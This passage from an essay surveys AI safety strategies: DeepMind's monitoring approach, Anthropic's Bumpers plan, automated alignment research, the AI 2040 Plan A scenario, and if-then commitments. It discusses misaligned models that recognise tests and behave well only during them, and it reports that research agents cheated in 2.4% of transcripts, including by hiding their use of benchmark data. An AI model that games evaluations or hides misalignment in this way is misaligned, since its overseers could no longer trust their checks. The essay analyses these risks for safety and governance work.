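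The strategy is weaker on signs of failure. Wentworth said he judged the work to be on schedule largely by gut feeling, and an outsider can't repeat that measurement. Much of the work also assumes that different minds learning about the same world arrive at much the same concepts. If this is false, several of his routes may fail together, like the five approaches with a 46% chance. He could improve the strategy by naming an experiment on the concepts inside real networks that would make him drop the assumption if it failed.

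### Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes two lines of defence against misaligned systems. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI assistance to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. They then monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it does not fully trust, so that serious harm would be hard to do even if the model were misaligned. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists the paper as the company's public alignment agenda, alongside several critiques.

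The paper favors these methods because they are available sooner, although they are rougher. Some alternatives might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they will be ready in time. The paper also says that technical work must go together with governance, because competition could otherwise push every company to lower its safety standards.

The best part of the document as a strategy is its list of background assumptions. One is that AI abilities won't stop at the human level. Another is approximate continuity, meaning that abilities won't leap far ahead after a small increase in computing power and research effort. If continuity holds, developers can find and correct the flaws in their methods on weaker systems before building stronger ones. The continuity assumption contradicts the most abrupt form of the sharp left turn, so Soares and DeepMind disagree about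 something definite. A large, unexpected jump between two similar models would be evidence against DeepMind's position.

The assumption of continuity is less reassuring than it sounds, because it relates progress to effort and computing power rather than to time. If AI systems speed up AI research tenfold, developers who once had a year between two models might have about five weeks to notice a flaw and fix it. The document also covers the open problems for each method more fully than the results that would lead the company to abandon one, so it has most of the parts of a strategy but no clear rule for when to switch methods.

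### Anthropic's portfolio and the charge of hoping

Anthropic published a different kind of strategy in *Core Views on AI Safety* in 2023. It did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or practically impossible, so it chose a portfolio of research that would be useful in different cases. If alignment proved easy, existing methods might be nearly enough. If it proved hard, progress would depend on more ambitious work, such as learning to interpret what happens inside a network. If it proved impossible, the company's job would be to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm. This gave the portfolio a rough rule for switching, but Anthropic did not say what evidence would show which case it was in, and it warned that signs of the worst case might be sudden and hard to spot.

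The closest thing to a current successor is Bumpers, a plan that an Anthropic researcher published on the company's Alignment Science Blog in 2025. He thinks people are unlikely to solve alignment adequately in time, and even less likely to know that they have. A definitive solution could take many years, and developers can't count on waiting that long, given weak regulation, competition and the benefits of using early AGI systems. He still expects that people can "muddle through" without deep understanding and probably reach a good outcome. Under the plan, developers build several largely independent checks for misalignment. When a check gives a warning, they return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.

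The commenter who described Anthropic's plan in 2026 as trying every method and hoping also gave reasons to think this hope was misplaced. He interpreted the company's own reports as showing that justified confidence in its models' alignment is falling as the models improve. He also argued that the alignment checks rely partly on models not yet being able to hide misalignment, an assumption that is becoming less reliable.

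In reply, the *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* author said this seemed quite possible, although he had not read the reports. The essay does describe the usual defence that each new model differs only a little from the last, so developers can apply their best methods to it and then use it to improve those methods. Bumpers adds a reason for not waiting until people understand more, and a rule for what to do after a warning. Together, these are enough to answer the charge that the company has only a collection of methods.

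Bumpers is still partly open to the charge that it relies on hope. Suppose three independent checks each catch 80% of misaligned models. All three would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of them. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model recognises all three as tests and behaves well during them, the chance of missing it is nearly 11%. Retraining until the warnings stop could make this worse, because it removes the models that fail the checks and keeps the ones that hide their misalignment well. Supporters of Bumpers therefore need evidence that the checks fail independently. They could, for example, deliberately train misaligned models, tell them about some of the checks, and see how many checks fail together.

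Not everyone at Anthropic thinks the problem is nearly solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for an internal audience there, argues that the wider problem is still open even though most current language models are pretty well aligned. The critical essay on technical philosophy guesses that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, may see little use in planning ahead because so much will depend on the situation at the time. If that is his view, it is a good reason to write a plan with branches, but the plan should still state what would lead the company to take each branch.

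### Asking AI to do the research

The hardest case for the standard is a strategy in which AI systems find the solution. OpenAI's Superalignment programme, started in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, took this approach. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it at very large scale. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

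Superalignment met much of the standard. Sutskever and Leike named a central difficulty, that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They planned to develop a training method for tasks that people cannot judge, check the resulting model, and then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether their checks caught them. They had a deadline and a budget but did not say what OpenAI would do if the tests went badly.

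The programme ended before it tested the idea. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Gwern.net's *‘AI safety’ tag*, a bibliography, includes a report by Kahn (2024), whose sources said OpenAI had never delivered the promised computing power. The programme's end is therefore poor evidence about automated alignment research, but it shows why Heilmeier's question about cost matters, since a strategy that depends on a fifth of a company's computing power needs some way to ensure that the company provides it.

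Leike moved to Anthropic and co-wrote Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their AI agents proposed and ran experiments on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and did better than human researchers. The task is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising a system smarter than themselves. Anthropic announced the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*, which asked whether language models could help alignment research keep up, since they already help develop their own successors.

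*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader experiment. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, tried to reduce one alignment failure at a time in a small language model. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. A monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. Each approved method got about half an hour of training on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

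The score was the share of the gap closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined across three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know that a further benchmark existed. Chen and colleagues threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best scores varied a lot between the ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
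|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive its answer | 60% |
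| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The leading methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests.

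Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after six hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, although all of them had read the same research literature first. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the people received $150.

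These results are less decisive than they sound, because the agents made more than 150 attempts on the deception task alone, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs and six researchers closed 20% on average, but the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Some of the difference between 85% and 20% therefore comes from comparing a heavily revised winner with an average first attempt. Anthropic and the paper both treat the result as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose what to measure, agents would find promising methods, and people would refine them.

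In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet's best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. This trial is the study's closest example of a weaker system aligning its successor, but the scores cover only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through long further training on other tasks.

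A monitor found the agents cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts, including attempts to resubmit the same method in the hope of a lucky score and to hide the use of benchmark data. Anthropic thinks it caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says later models may not. The agents were also not very original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, though they improved it.

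### Does a plan to find a plan meet the standard?

When a failure is well understood, a research strategy can specify how to tell whether it is working. Chen and colleagues had a definite target, a measure of progress, a hidden benchmark and rules for rejecting methods. If the gains had disappeared on the hidden benchmark, it would have been clear that the approach was not working.

But they chose these failures because they could measure them. They contrast them with harder tasks, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, and cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues (2026) that automated research on such tasks can be dangerous because people may not notice its errors. Many failures that matter for AGI could be of this kind, and some may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark.

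People also disagree about whether AI assistants help with safety more than they speed up the danger. Critics of OpenAI's plan pointed out that an assistant good enough for alignment research would probably also help people build more capable systems. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argued that companies can train AI most easily on work with checkable answers, and that alignment research has fewer of those than software engineering. Another thought the published results on automated safety research were already stronger than those on automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments often need less computing power. The first replied that those results were not typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence. The August study offers some support to both, because its agents did well, but on work with checkable answers.

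If AI searches for a solution, people have to recognise a good one instead of finding it themselves. This often helps in mathematics, where checking a proof may take an afternoon and finding it may take years. Without a reliable check, though, producing more proposals can leave people worse off. Suppose AI researchers submit 100 proposals, of which five are sound, and human reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones. On average they accept 4.5 sound proposals and 9.5 flawed ones, so only about a third of the accepted proposals are sound. If the AI gets better at writing persuasively and the reviewers accept 30% of the flawed proposals, the share falls to about one in seven.

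A company that wants AI to find the solution should therefore explain how people will judge the AI's answers, and why the systems doing the research are safe enough to use before the solution is found. Training by debate, the subject of the safety case sketch, is one attempt to help people judge the answers. Partway through the research, the company can also test its automated researchers on problems whose answers experts know but have withheld, and test its reviewers by mixing persuasive but flawed proposals in with the real ones. It should decide beforehand how many of these flaws the reviewers may miss before it stops relying on the research.

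## What can be required of an account of how the danger is overcome?

In military strategy, a theory of victory explains how the fighting will produce the political result that a government wants. In December 1916, for example, the head of the German naval staff calculated that if submarines sank 600,000 tons of shipping a month, Britain would have to ask for peace within five months. From February to June 1917, the submarines sank about that much a month on average. But Britain organised convoys, the United States joined the war, and Britain didn't ask for peace. The theory was wrong about what sinking that much shipping would achieve.

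Convergence Analysis's 2024 definition for AI governance likewise joins a strategy to an end state. To judge a particular account, it helps to break its strategy down into steps, the actors who must take them, and the conditions under which those actors could and would do so. We can reasonably require all of this today, because nobody needs to know how to align an AGI in order to describe it.

The account has to end in a state where the danger has passed. A treaty that delays AGI by five years doesn't qualify, because the danger may be as great when the delay ends as it was when it began. The delay helps only if somebody uses the five years to reduce the danger, and that work is a further step with its own actors and conditions.

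### What a technical solution would leave open

Suppose a company finds a method that reliably aligns a superintelligence but adds a year to training, and publishes a complete blueprint. A rival six months behind could take the lead by skipping the method, and might tell itself that its own quicker precautions are good enough. A foreign government might suspect that the blueprint is a trick to slow it down. The method prevents a catastrophe only if everyone able to build such a system uses it, and publishing the blueprint doesn't ensure that they will.

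The dangers of war and concentrated power that Delaney and colleagues describe would also remain even if AGI were aligned, so a theory of victory has to cover who controls the aligned systems and why others would tolerate that.

An account of how the danger is overcome can include "researchers solve alignment" as a step without describing the solution. But it should explain where the researchers will get the time and computing power, and how anyone will know that they have succeeded.

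### Plan A, step by step

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race between the United States and China ends badly. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario about what people should do instead. *AI 2040* presents this course, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction, though plausible enough to aim for. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's guide to the scenario and its supplements, notes that the project recommends carrying out Plan A but predicts the effects that follow from it in the story.

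The first step in the scenario is an agreement between the United States and China to slow down together. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president proposes the agreement in 2029. China accepts because its leaders fear the same dangers and fear losing the race. The two governments don't trust each other, so each has to be able to check what the other is doing.

The two governments start with the chips, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips in datacentres that are hard to hide, and only a few factories can make the chips. In Hamamoto's description, companies that have bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) declare them first, and within a year inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. Meanwhile, everyone pauses training, though companies can go on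 running existing models. Each government fits devices in the other's datacentres to verify that nobody is training a new model. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

In 2030 training resumes under a rule called total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and keep secret only the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. If anyone objects to a method, governments negotiate over whether to ban it. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this would help because METR had to justify to the companies in advance each question it wanted to ask about risk. A friend of the employee compared this to inspecting a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any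 unlocked doors. The employee also thinks full transparency would be very hard to get, since companies would lose enormously valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead.

The two countries slow AI development by setting a ceiling on capability, which they raise together. They try to make progress come mostly from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. In 2035 AI systems match top human experts in every field, and the countries stop raising the ceiling. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded datacentres, monitored by people and by AI systems from other companies.

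In the scenario, regulators trust the systems enough by 2040 to loosen the rules, and a cautious advance to superintelligence begins. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived around 2030. The 2040 date isn't a deadline, and Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped to write the scenario, says that people should give the trusted AI systems of 2040 until 2100 if they ask for it.

The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. By then the world would have far more chips than in 2029, so a new race would go faster than the one the agreement stopped. To prevent such a race, the United States builds its new datacentres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal ends, each country can quickly move to seize the other's datacentres, and the owner would destroy its chips before letting that happen. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

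Plan A has all the parts of a theory of victory, in unusual detail. The theory's weakest part is the step in which researchers solve alignment. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that the plan includes too little about how companies will be rewarded for safety research, although the whole plan depends on that research succeeding.

### The odds, and the other plans

The authors do not expect governments to follow their advice. Five of them put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of a late July interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gave a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

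He has a point, because the chance that people adopt a plan is different from the chance that it works if they do. Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the alternatives in a supplement. Hamamoto reports his estimates, which assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, together with the five authors' odds that each one happens:

| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
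|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that A is substantially better than B, C and D. By his estimate, even the best plan ends in an AI takeover more than a quarter of the time.

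Another option, Plan S, is an indefinite halt to more capable AI. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they prefer A because they expect any agreement to break down eventually, and a halt would leave researchers with less progress on alignment when the race restarted. Astral Codex Ten gives further reasons for not waiting too long. Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lapsed after a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the few chips that inspectors missed might succeed after more than ten years, and dangerous training might eventually need only a university's hardware.

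Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the scenario, had already used the letters A to D in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) to sort plans by how much political will exists, from most to least. In Plan A, there is a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the American government helps its companies gain time. In Plan C, the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. In Plan D, a small group of employees does what it can with a small share of the computing power.

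The lower plans are more useful as fallbacks in Greenblatt's scheme, where they are circumstances in which people may find themselves, than in *AI 2040*, where they are mainly options for a president to reject. A safety researcher at a company cannot choose an international agreement, but can work out beforehand what to do with ten colleagues and a small budget. On the odds given in *AI 2040*, that preparation is more likely to be needed than a treaty.

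The AI Futures Project has since moved a little in this direction. In August 2026 it suggested that the United States might start with domestic regulation and try to turn it into an international agreement later. The options included a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a rule allowing companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. These first steps don't need China's consent, and the group expects them to slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models.

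### The objection about algorithms

The scenario's rules apply mostly to large clusters of chips, while ideas circulate freely. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that this might not prevent extinction, because if researchers keep publishing, one of them may find an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Controlling giant datacentres would then achieve little. The commenter wanted governments to restrict AI research much as they restrict knowledge about nuclear weapons, with security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading it. The commenter also wanted Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

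An author replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to assess the risks and the companies' safety cases. The author was open to them if there were political will and a way to limit the harm. In another reply, the authors argued that publication slows the search for algorithms, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that it must share with its competitors. They accepted that some algorithmic progress would continue, and thought that alignment probably couldn't be solved without it.

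Other participants in the thread objected to the commenter's alternative because, if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly run it without the other being able to tell. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

The more likely such a discovery is, the more serious the original objection is. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says that sudden architectural breakthroughs have rarely worked with much less computing power than the frontier uses, and asks why they would become more common under Plan A. But Plan A holds algorithms back while letting the stock of chips grow enormously, so there would be far more hardware to run a large improvement on if somebody found one.

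The claim about incentives is also weaker than it first looked. Researchers like to publish, and the first company to use a discovery gains something even if it can't keep the discovery secret. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, a co-author, had accepted on a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mostly on regulation, and that transparency alone won't be enough.

That gives regulators a lot to do, and one commenter wrote a short scenario to test whether they could manage it. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the model has also become smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that a datacentre in the ocean is harming fish. By the time the staff have talked to their Indian counterparts, several other companies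 have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes models more likely to scheme, and the president has to threaten other leaders over a technical score. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold this way, and would rather destroy the chip factories, since governments are better at controlling physical objects. An author replied that destroying the factories might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then matter more, because nobody else would have many.

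### Would the two governments agree?

Other critics doubt the first step. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, says a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. Inspectors can check whether a country is keeping an agreement, but the American and Chinese governments would still need a reason to make one. Although both may fear uncontrolled AI, they also care who is ahead. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

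He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw, and treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. A commenter on the announcement made the related point that "China" covers people with different interests, since a treaty could make the average Chinese citizen richer while reducing the power of the leaders who have to sign it. The scenario describes the conflicting interests on the American side much more carefully. Someone answered that those Chinese leaders would be in greater danger if they lost the race. That may be true, but it gives them a reason to sign only if they believe that they are losing and that losing would be fatal.

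A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the scenario specifies in detail how each country could destroy the other's datacentres, but includes no procedure in the agreement for settling a dispute before that point. In the scenario's version of 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use, which American regulators think is dangerous and Chinese regulators don't. The president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. A government would want to see a procedure for settling such disputes before making much of its economy vulnerable to its rival.

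The critic adds that nuclear deterrence benefits from a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch. If AI made a dangerous advance, leaders would probably hear experts disagree about it, and a country might act by mistake or to gain an unrelated advantage. An author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through under Plan A would be better than the present race. The author added that anyone with a better procedure should propose it.

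The comparison with the present race answers the charge that Plan A is worse than nothing, but it doesn't answer the critic's main point, that the gap could stop governments from signing. It is reasonable to require a theory of victory to explain why each actor would take its step. Plan A explains why China might join the talks, but not why either government would accept these terms.

### Multiplying the steps

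Plan A needs at least six things to go right: the United States proposes the deal, China accepts, verification works, regulators slow the spread of better algorithms, the deal lasts long enough, and researchers solve alignment in the time it buys. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, so the plan would probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

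Fallbacks improve the odds. Domestic regulation, for example, might be a fallback for the first step if a president isn't ready to propose an international deal. If a fallback would work 80% of the time when the first attempt fails, the chance of getting past that step rises from 80% to 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 96%. With such fallbacks for two of the six steps, the chance of getting past all six is 0.8⁴ × 0.96², or about 38%.

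The fallback has to be able to succeed where the first attempt failed. If the public's indifference to AI defeats the international proposal, it may defeat domestic regulation too. Suppose each fallback works only 40% of the time when it is needed. Each of the two steps then has an 88% chance of success, and the whole plan about 32%. Removing a step takes the original plan from 26% to 33%, so removing one step can help slightly more than adding two poor fallbacks. This is part of the attraction of Plan S, which the authors admit would be harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong.

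Eighty per cent is generous for some of the steps. Friedman reports that the authors' own analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Using 52% instead of 80% for the fifth step lowers the combined probability from 26% to 17%. Collapse may not be fatal if alignment research finishes early or if destroying the chips leaves the world no worse off than before, which is why the scheme involving Canada and Mongolia matters so much to the plan.

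The same arithmetic can make any plan look hopeless. A critic could divide "verification works" into declaring the chips and inspecting them, give each part 80%, and bring the total down to 21%, although nothing about the plan has changed. If verification as a whole has an 80% chance, two equally likely parts should each get about 89%. The calculation also covers only one route, and people may reach safety by another. The calculation is more useful for finding the weakest step than for deciding whether the plan will succeed.

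### Does detail make a plan less credible?

Every extra detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. A deal between the United States and China is more likely than a deal between them in 2029 that puts American datacentres in Mongolia. Yet readers often find the detailed story more convincing, because they can picture it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, describes the scenario as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and says it will probably make the future seem more familiar than it will be. Readers may also distrust some of the scenario's numbers, such as economic growth of about 50% in a single year.

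But improbable details count against the plan only if it depends on them, and most of these could be wrong without harming it. The datacentres could be in other countries, as long as each owner's rival could still threaten them, and the deal could come in 2028.

The detail also lets people find mistakes. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued for writing plans down. AGI might arrive within a few years, and he worried that so few detailed plans for that possibility were public, where others could discuss and improve them. The AI Futures Project calls its version of this "scenario scrutiny". The group thinks most proposals for AI policy prove unworkable, or much messier than their supporters admitted, when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, another critical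 essay, likewise praises the group for writing down what it would do year by year, because an abstract proposal is hard to test on paper.

The dispute over learning AI shows how this works. If the account had stated only that an international body would regulate dangerous research, readers might have assumed that the body would have a voting rule or a court. Because the account had to narrate a particular quarrel, it described a telephone call with shouting, and a critic noticed that there was no procedure.

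Scenario scrutiny has a weakness too, since the people who write the story also choose what goes wrong in it. They can give the regulators good judgment and have the president call at the right moment. The story about the Indian company and the fish is also invented, but it ends badly. Comparing the two stories shows that Plan A depends heavily on how competent the regulators are, but it doesn't show which one is closer to the truth. Judging that requires evidence from outside the stories, such as how quickly existing regulators have dealt with a new technique.

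Authors can help by stating the conditions that a step needs. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, does this for one of Plan A's most disputed steps, the building of huge new datacentres during the slowdown. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that he thinks this is a good idea only if scaling up quickly brings large benefits and both verification and the arrangement for destroying the chips are reliable. Governments could test the verification equipment before they build anything.

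## What can be required of a procedure with checkpoints?

Larsen's conditions for building more datacentres are close to a checkpoint procedure. A government that accepted them would know what has to be true before it goes ahead, but not how reliable the verification must be, who judges that, or what to do if the answer is unclear.

A complete checkpoint procedure is a rule for acting on evidence, and it has five parts. Someone measures something definite. A threshold divides the results. Each possible result has an action attached, including a result that nobody can interpret. A named person or body decides which result has occurred. Finally, something stops people from changing the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The vaccine trial's protocol has all five parts. It has the fifth because everyone can compare the board's decision with what the researchers wrote down beforehand.

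Like the parts of a theory of victory, all five are reasonable things to ask for now.

### If-then commitments

The usual name for this idea, "if-then commitment", comes from Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Such a commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place", and the developer delays the model if the protections aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would first have to make sure customers could not easily get that help from it.

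The main attraction of such a rule is that people can adopt it without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who thinks AI will never help a novice build a weapon can sign the commitment, expecting never to have to act on it. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that these frameworks resemble a proposal by a group of prominent researchers for "a forward-looking design, or blueprint, for AI policy". The researchers used "blueprint" to mean a map from conditions to responses, which is a checkpoint procedure and not a specification of a solution.

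Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) offered six candidates for the capability in the "if" of an if-then commitment. He did not expect the early versions of these commitments to be good. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared the companies' commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough version that a firm releases to find out what is wrong with it. Rigorous research on the risks could take decades, so he thought companies should try something in the meantime and keep revising it. He suggested that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list the open questions and eventually settle them.

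This is sensible, but it conflicts with the fifth part of the procedure. If a company is allowed to revise its rule whenever it learns something, it might also revise the rule when a rival is about to release a better model, and it would probably justify that change by saying it had learned something.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, shows how far standards can move by proposing that companies act as though they had written their commitments a few years ago. A rule from 2020 might have required a pause once an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. The post lists behaviors like these and claims that systems have now shown, or nearly shown, all of them. But a rule from 2020 might have been a poor one, since a weak model that pretends to be aligned in a laboratory is a warning but can't do much harm. Still, a company that drops an old threshold can be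 asked what it has learned since then that makes the threshold a bad one.

The procedure could also make the rule harder to loosen than to tighten. A stricter threshold might apply at once, while a looser one might need several months' public notice and the consent of someone who gains nothing from the next release. The looser threshold would never apply to a model that had already crossed the old one.

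### How much a test is worth

The measurement usually gets less attention than the threshold, although a threshold is no better than the test behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that developers build 100 systems and 20 are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones:

| | Dangerous (20) | Safe (80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
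| Passed | 4 | 72 | 76 |

Of the 76 systems that pass, four are dangerous, or about 5%. Before the test, the figure was 20%.

Now suppose that some of the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well during it, so that it catches only 40% of them. Twelve dangerous systems pass along with the same 72 safe ones, so about 14% of the systems that pass are dangerous. The test has become much worse, but it flags only 16 systems instead of 24, and half of those turn out on closer inspection to be safe, instead of a third. Managers might conclude that the systems were getting safer and the test was too strict.

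Repeating the test can cause a similar problem. If a company may run the original test three times and needs only one pass, and the results are independent, a dangerous system has a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of passing. Almost every safe system also passes, and about 11% of all systems that pass are dangerous. The rule should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance.

These figures are all for the case where 20% of the systems are dangerous, and nobody knows the real share. If half were dangerous, 18% of the systems that passed the original test would be dangerous. A company therefore can't use the test's accuracy alone to calculate the probability that a system that passes is safe.

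A procedure with checkpoints should come with estimates of how often its tests catch dangerous models and how often they flag safe ones by mistake. Researchers can estimate the detection rate on models they have deliberately made dangerous. The procedure should also include evidence that detection doesn't fall when a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers could look for this by telling some of the dangerous models about the test and checking whether it catches a smaller share of them than of the others. The estimated detection rate may still be too high, because a model made dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident.

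The measurement also goes out of date. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them. So a company has to recheck its tests for each new generation of models. If it can't show that a test still works, the safest rule is to treat a pass as inconclusive.

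### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted the best-known procedure of this type, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described it the following year as a pledge not to release systems above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped it would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually lead governments to make them binding.

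The policy borrows its structure from the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains the two levels that mattered at the time. A model at AI Safety Level 2 might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but unreliably or with no more detail than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. For a level 3 model, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do this immediately, it had to use a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing its release.

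In February 2025, shortly before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due out, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

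The procedure worked in this case. People knew what to look for and raised the alarm, and the company waited even though the timing was bad. But the delay was only a week, and the test results were what everyone wanted for commercial reasons. The decision was also up to the chief executive, who was negotiating with investors at the time. The episode is evidence that Anthropic would pause to run a test, but not of what it would have done if the result had been bad and no fix was in sight.

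A year later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

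Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

This argument has some merit. If a rival is going to build an equally dangerous system anyway, one company's restraint removes only its own share of the danger. The original hope had also been only partly fulfilled. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies, but the United States had no federal law to hold every company to them. On Karnofsky's view of early commitments, a company that learns this should revise its rule.

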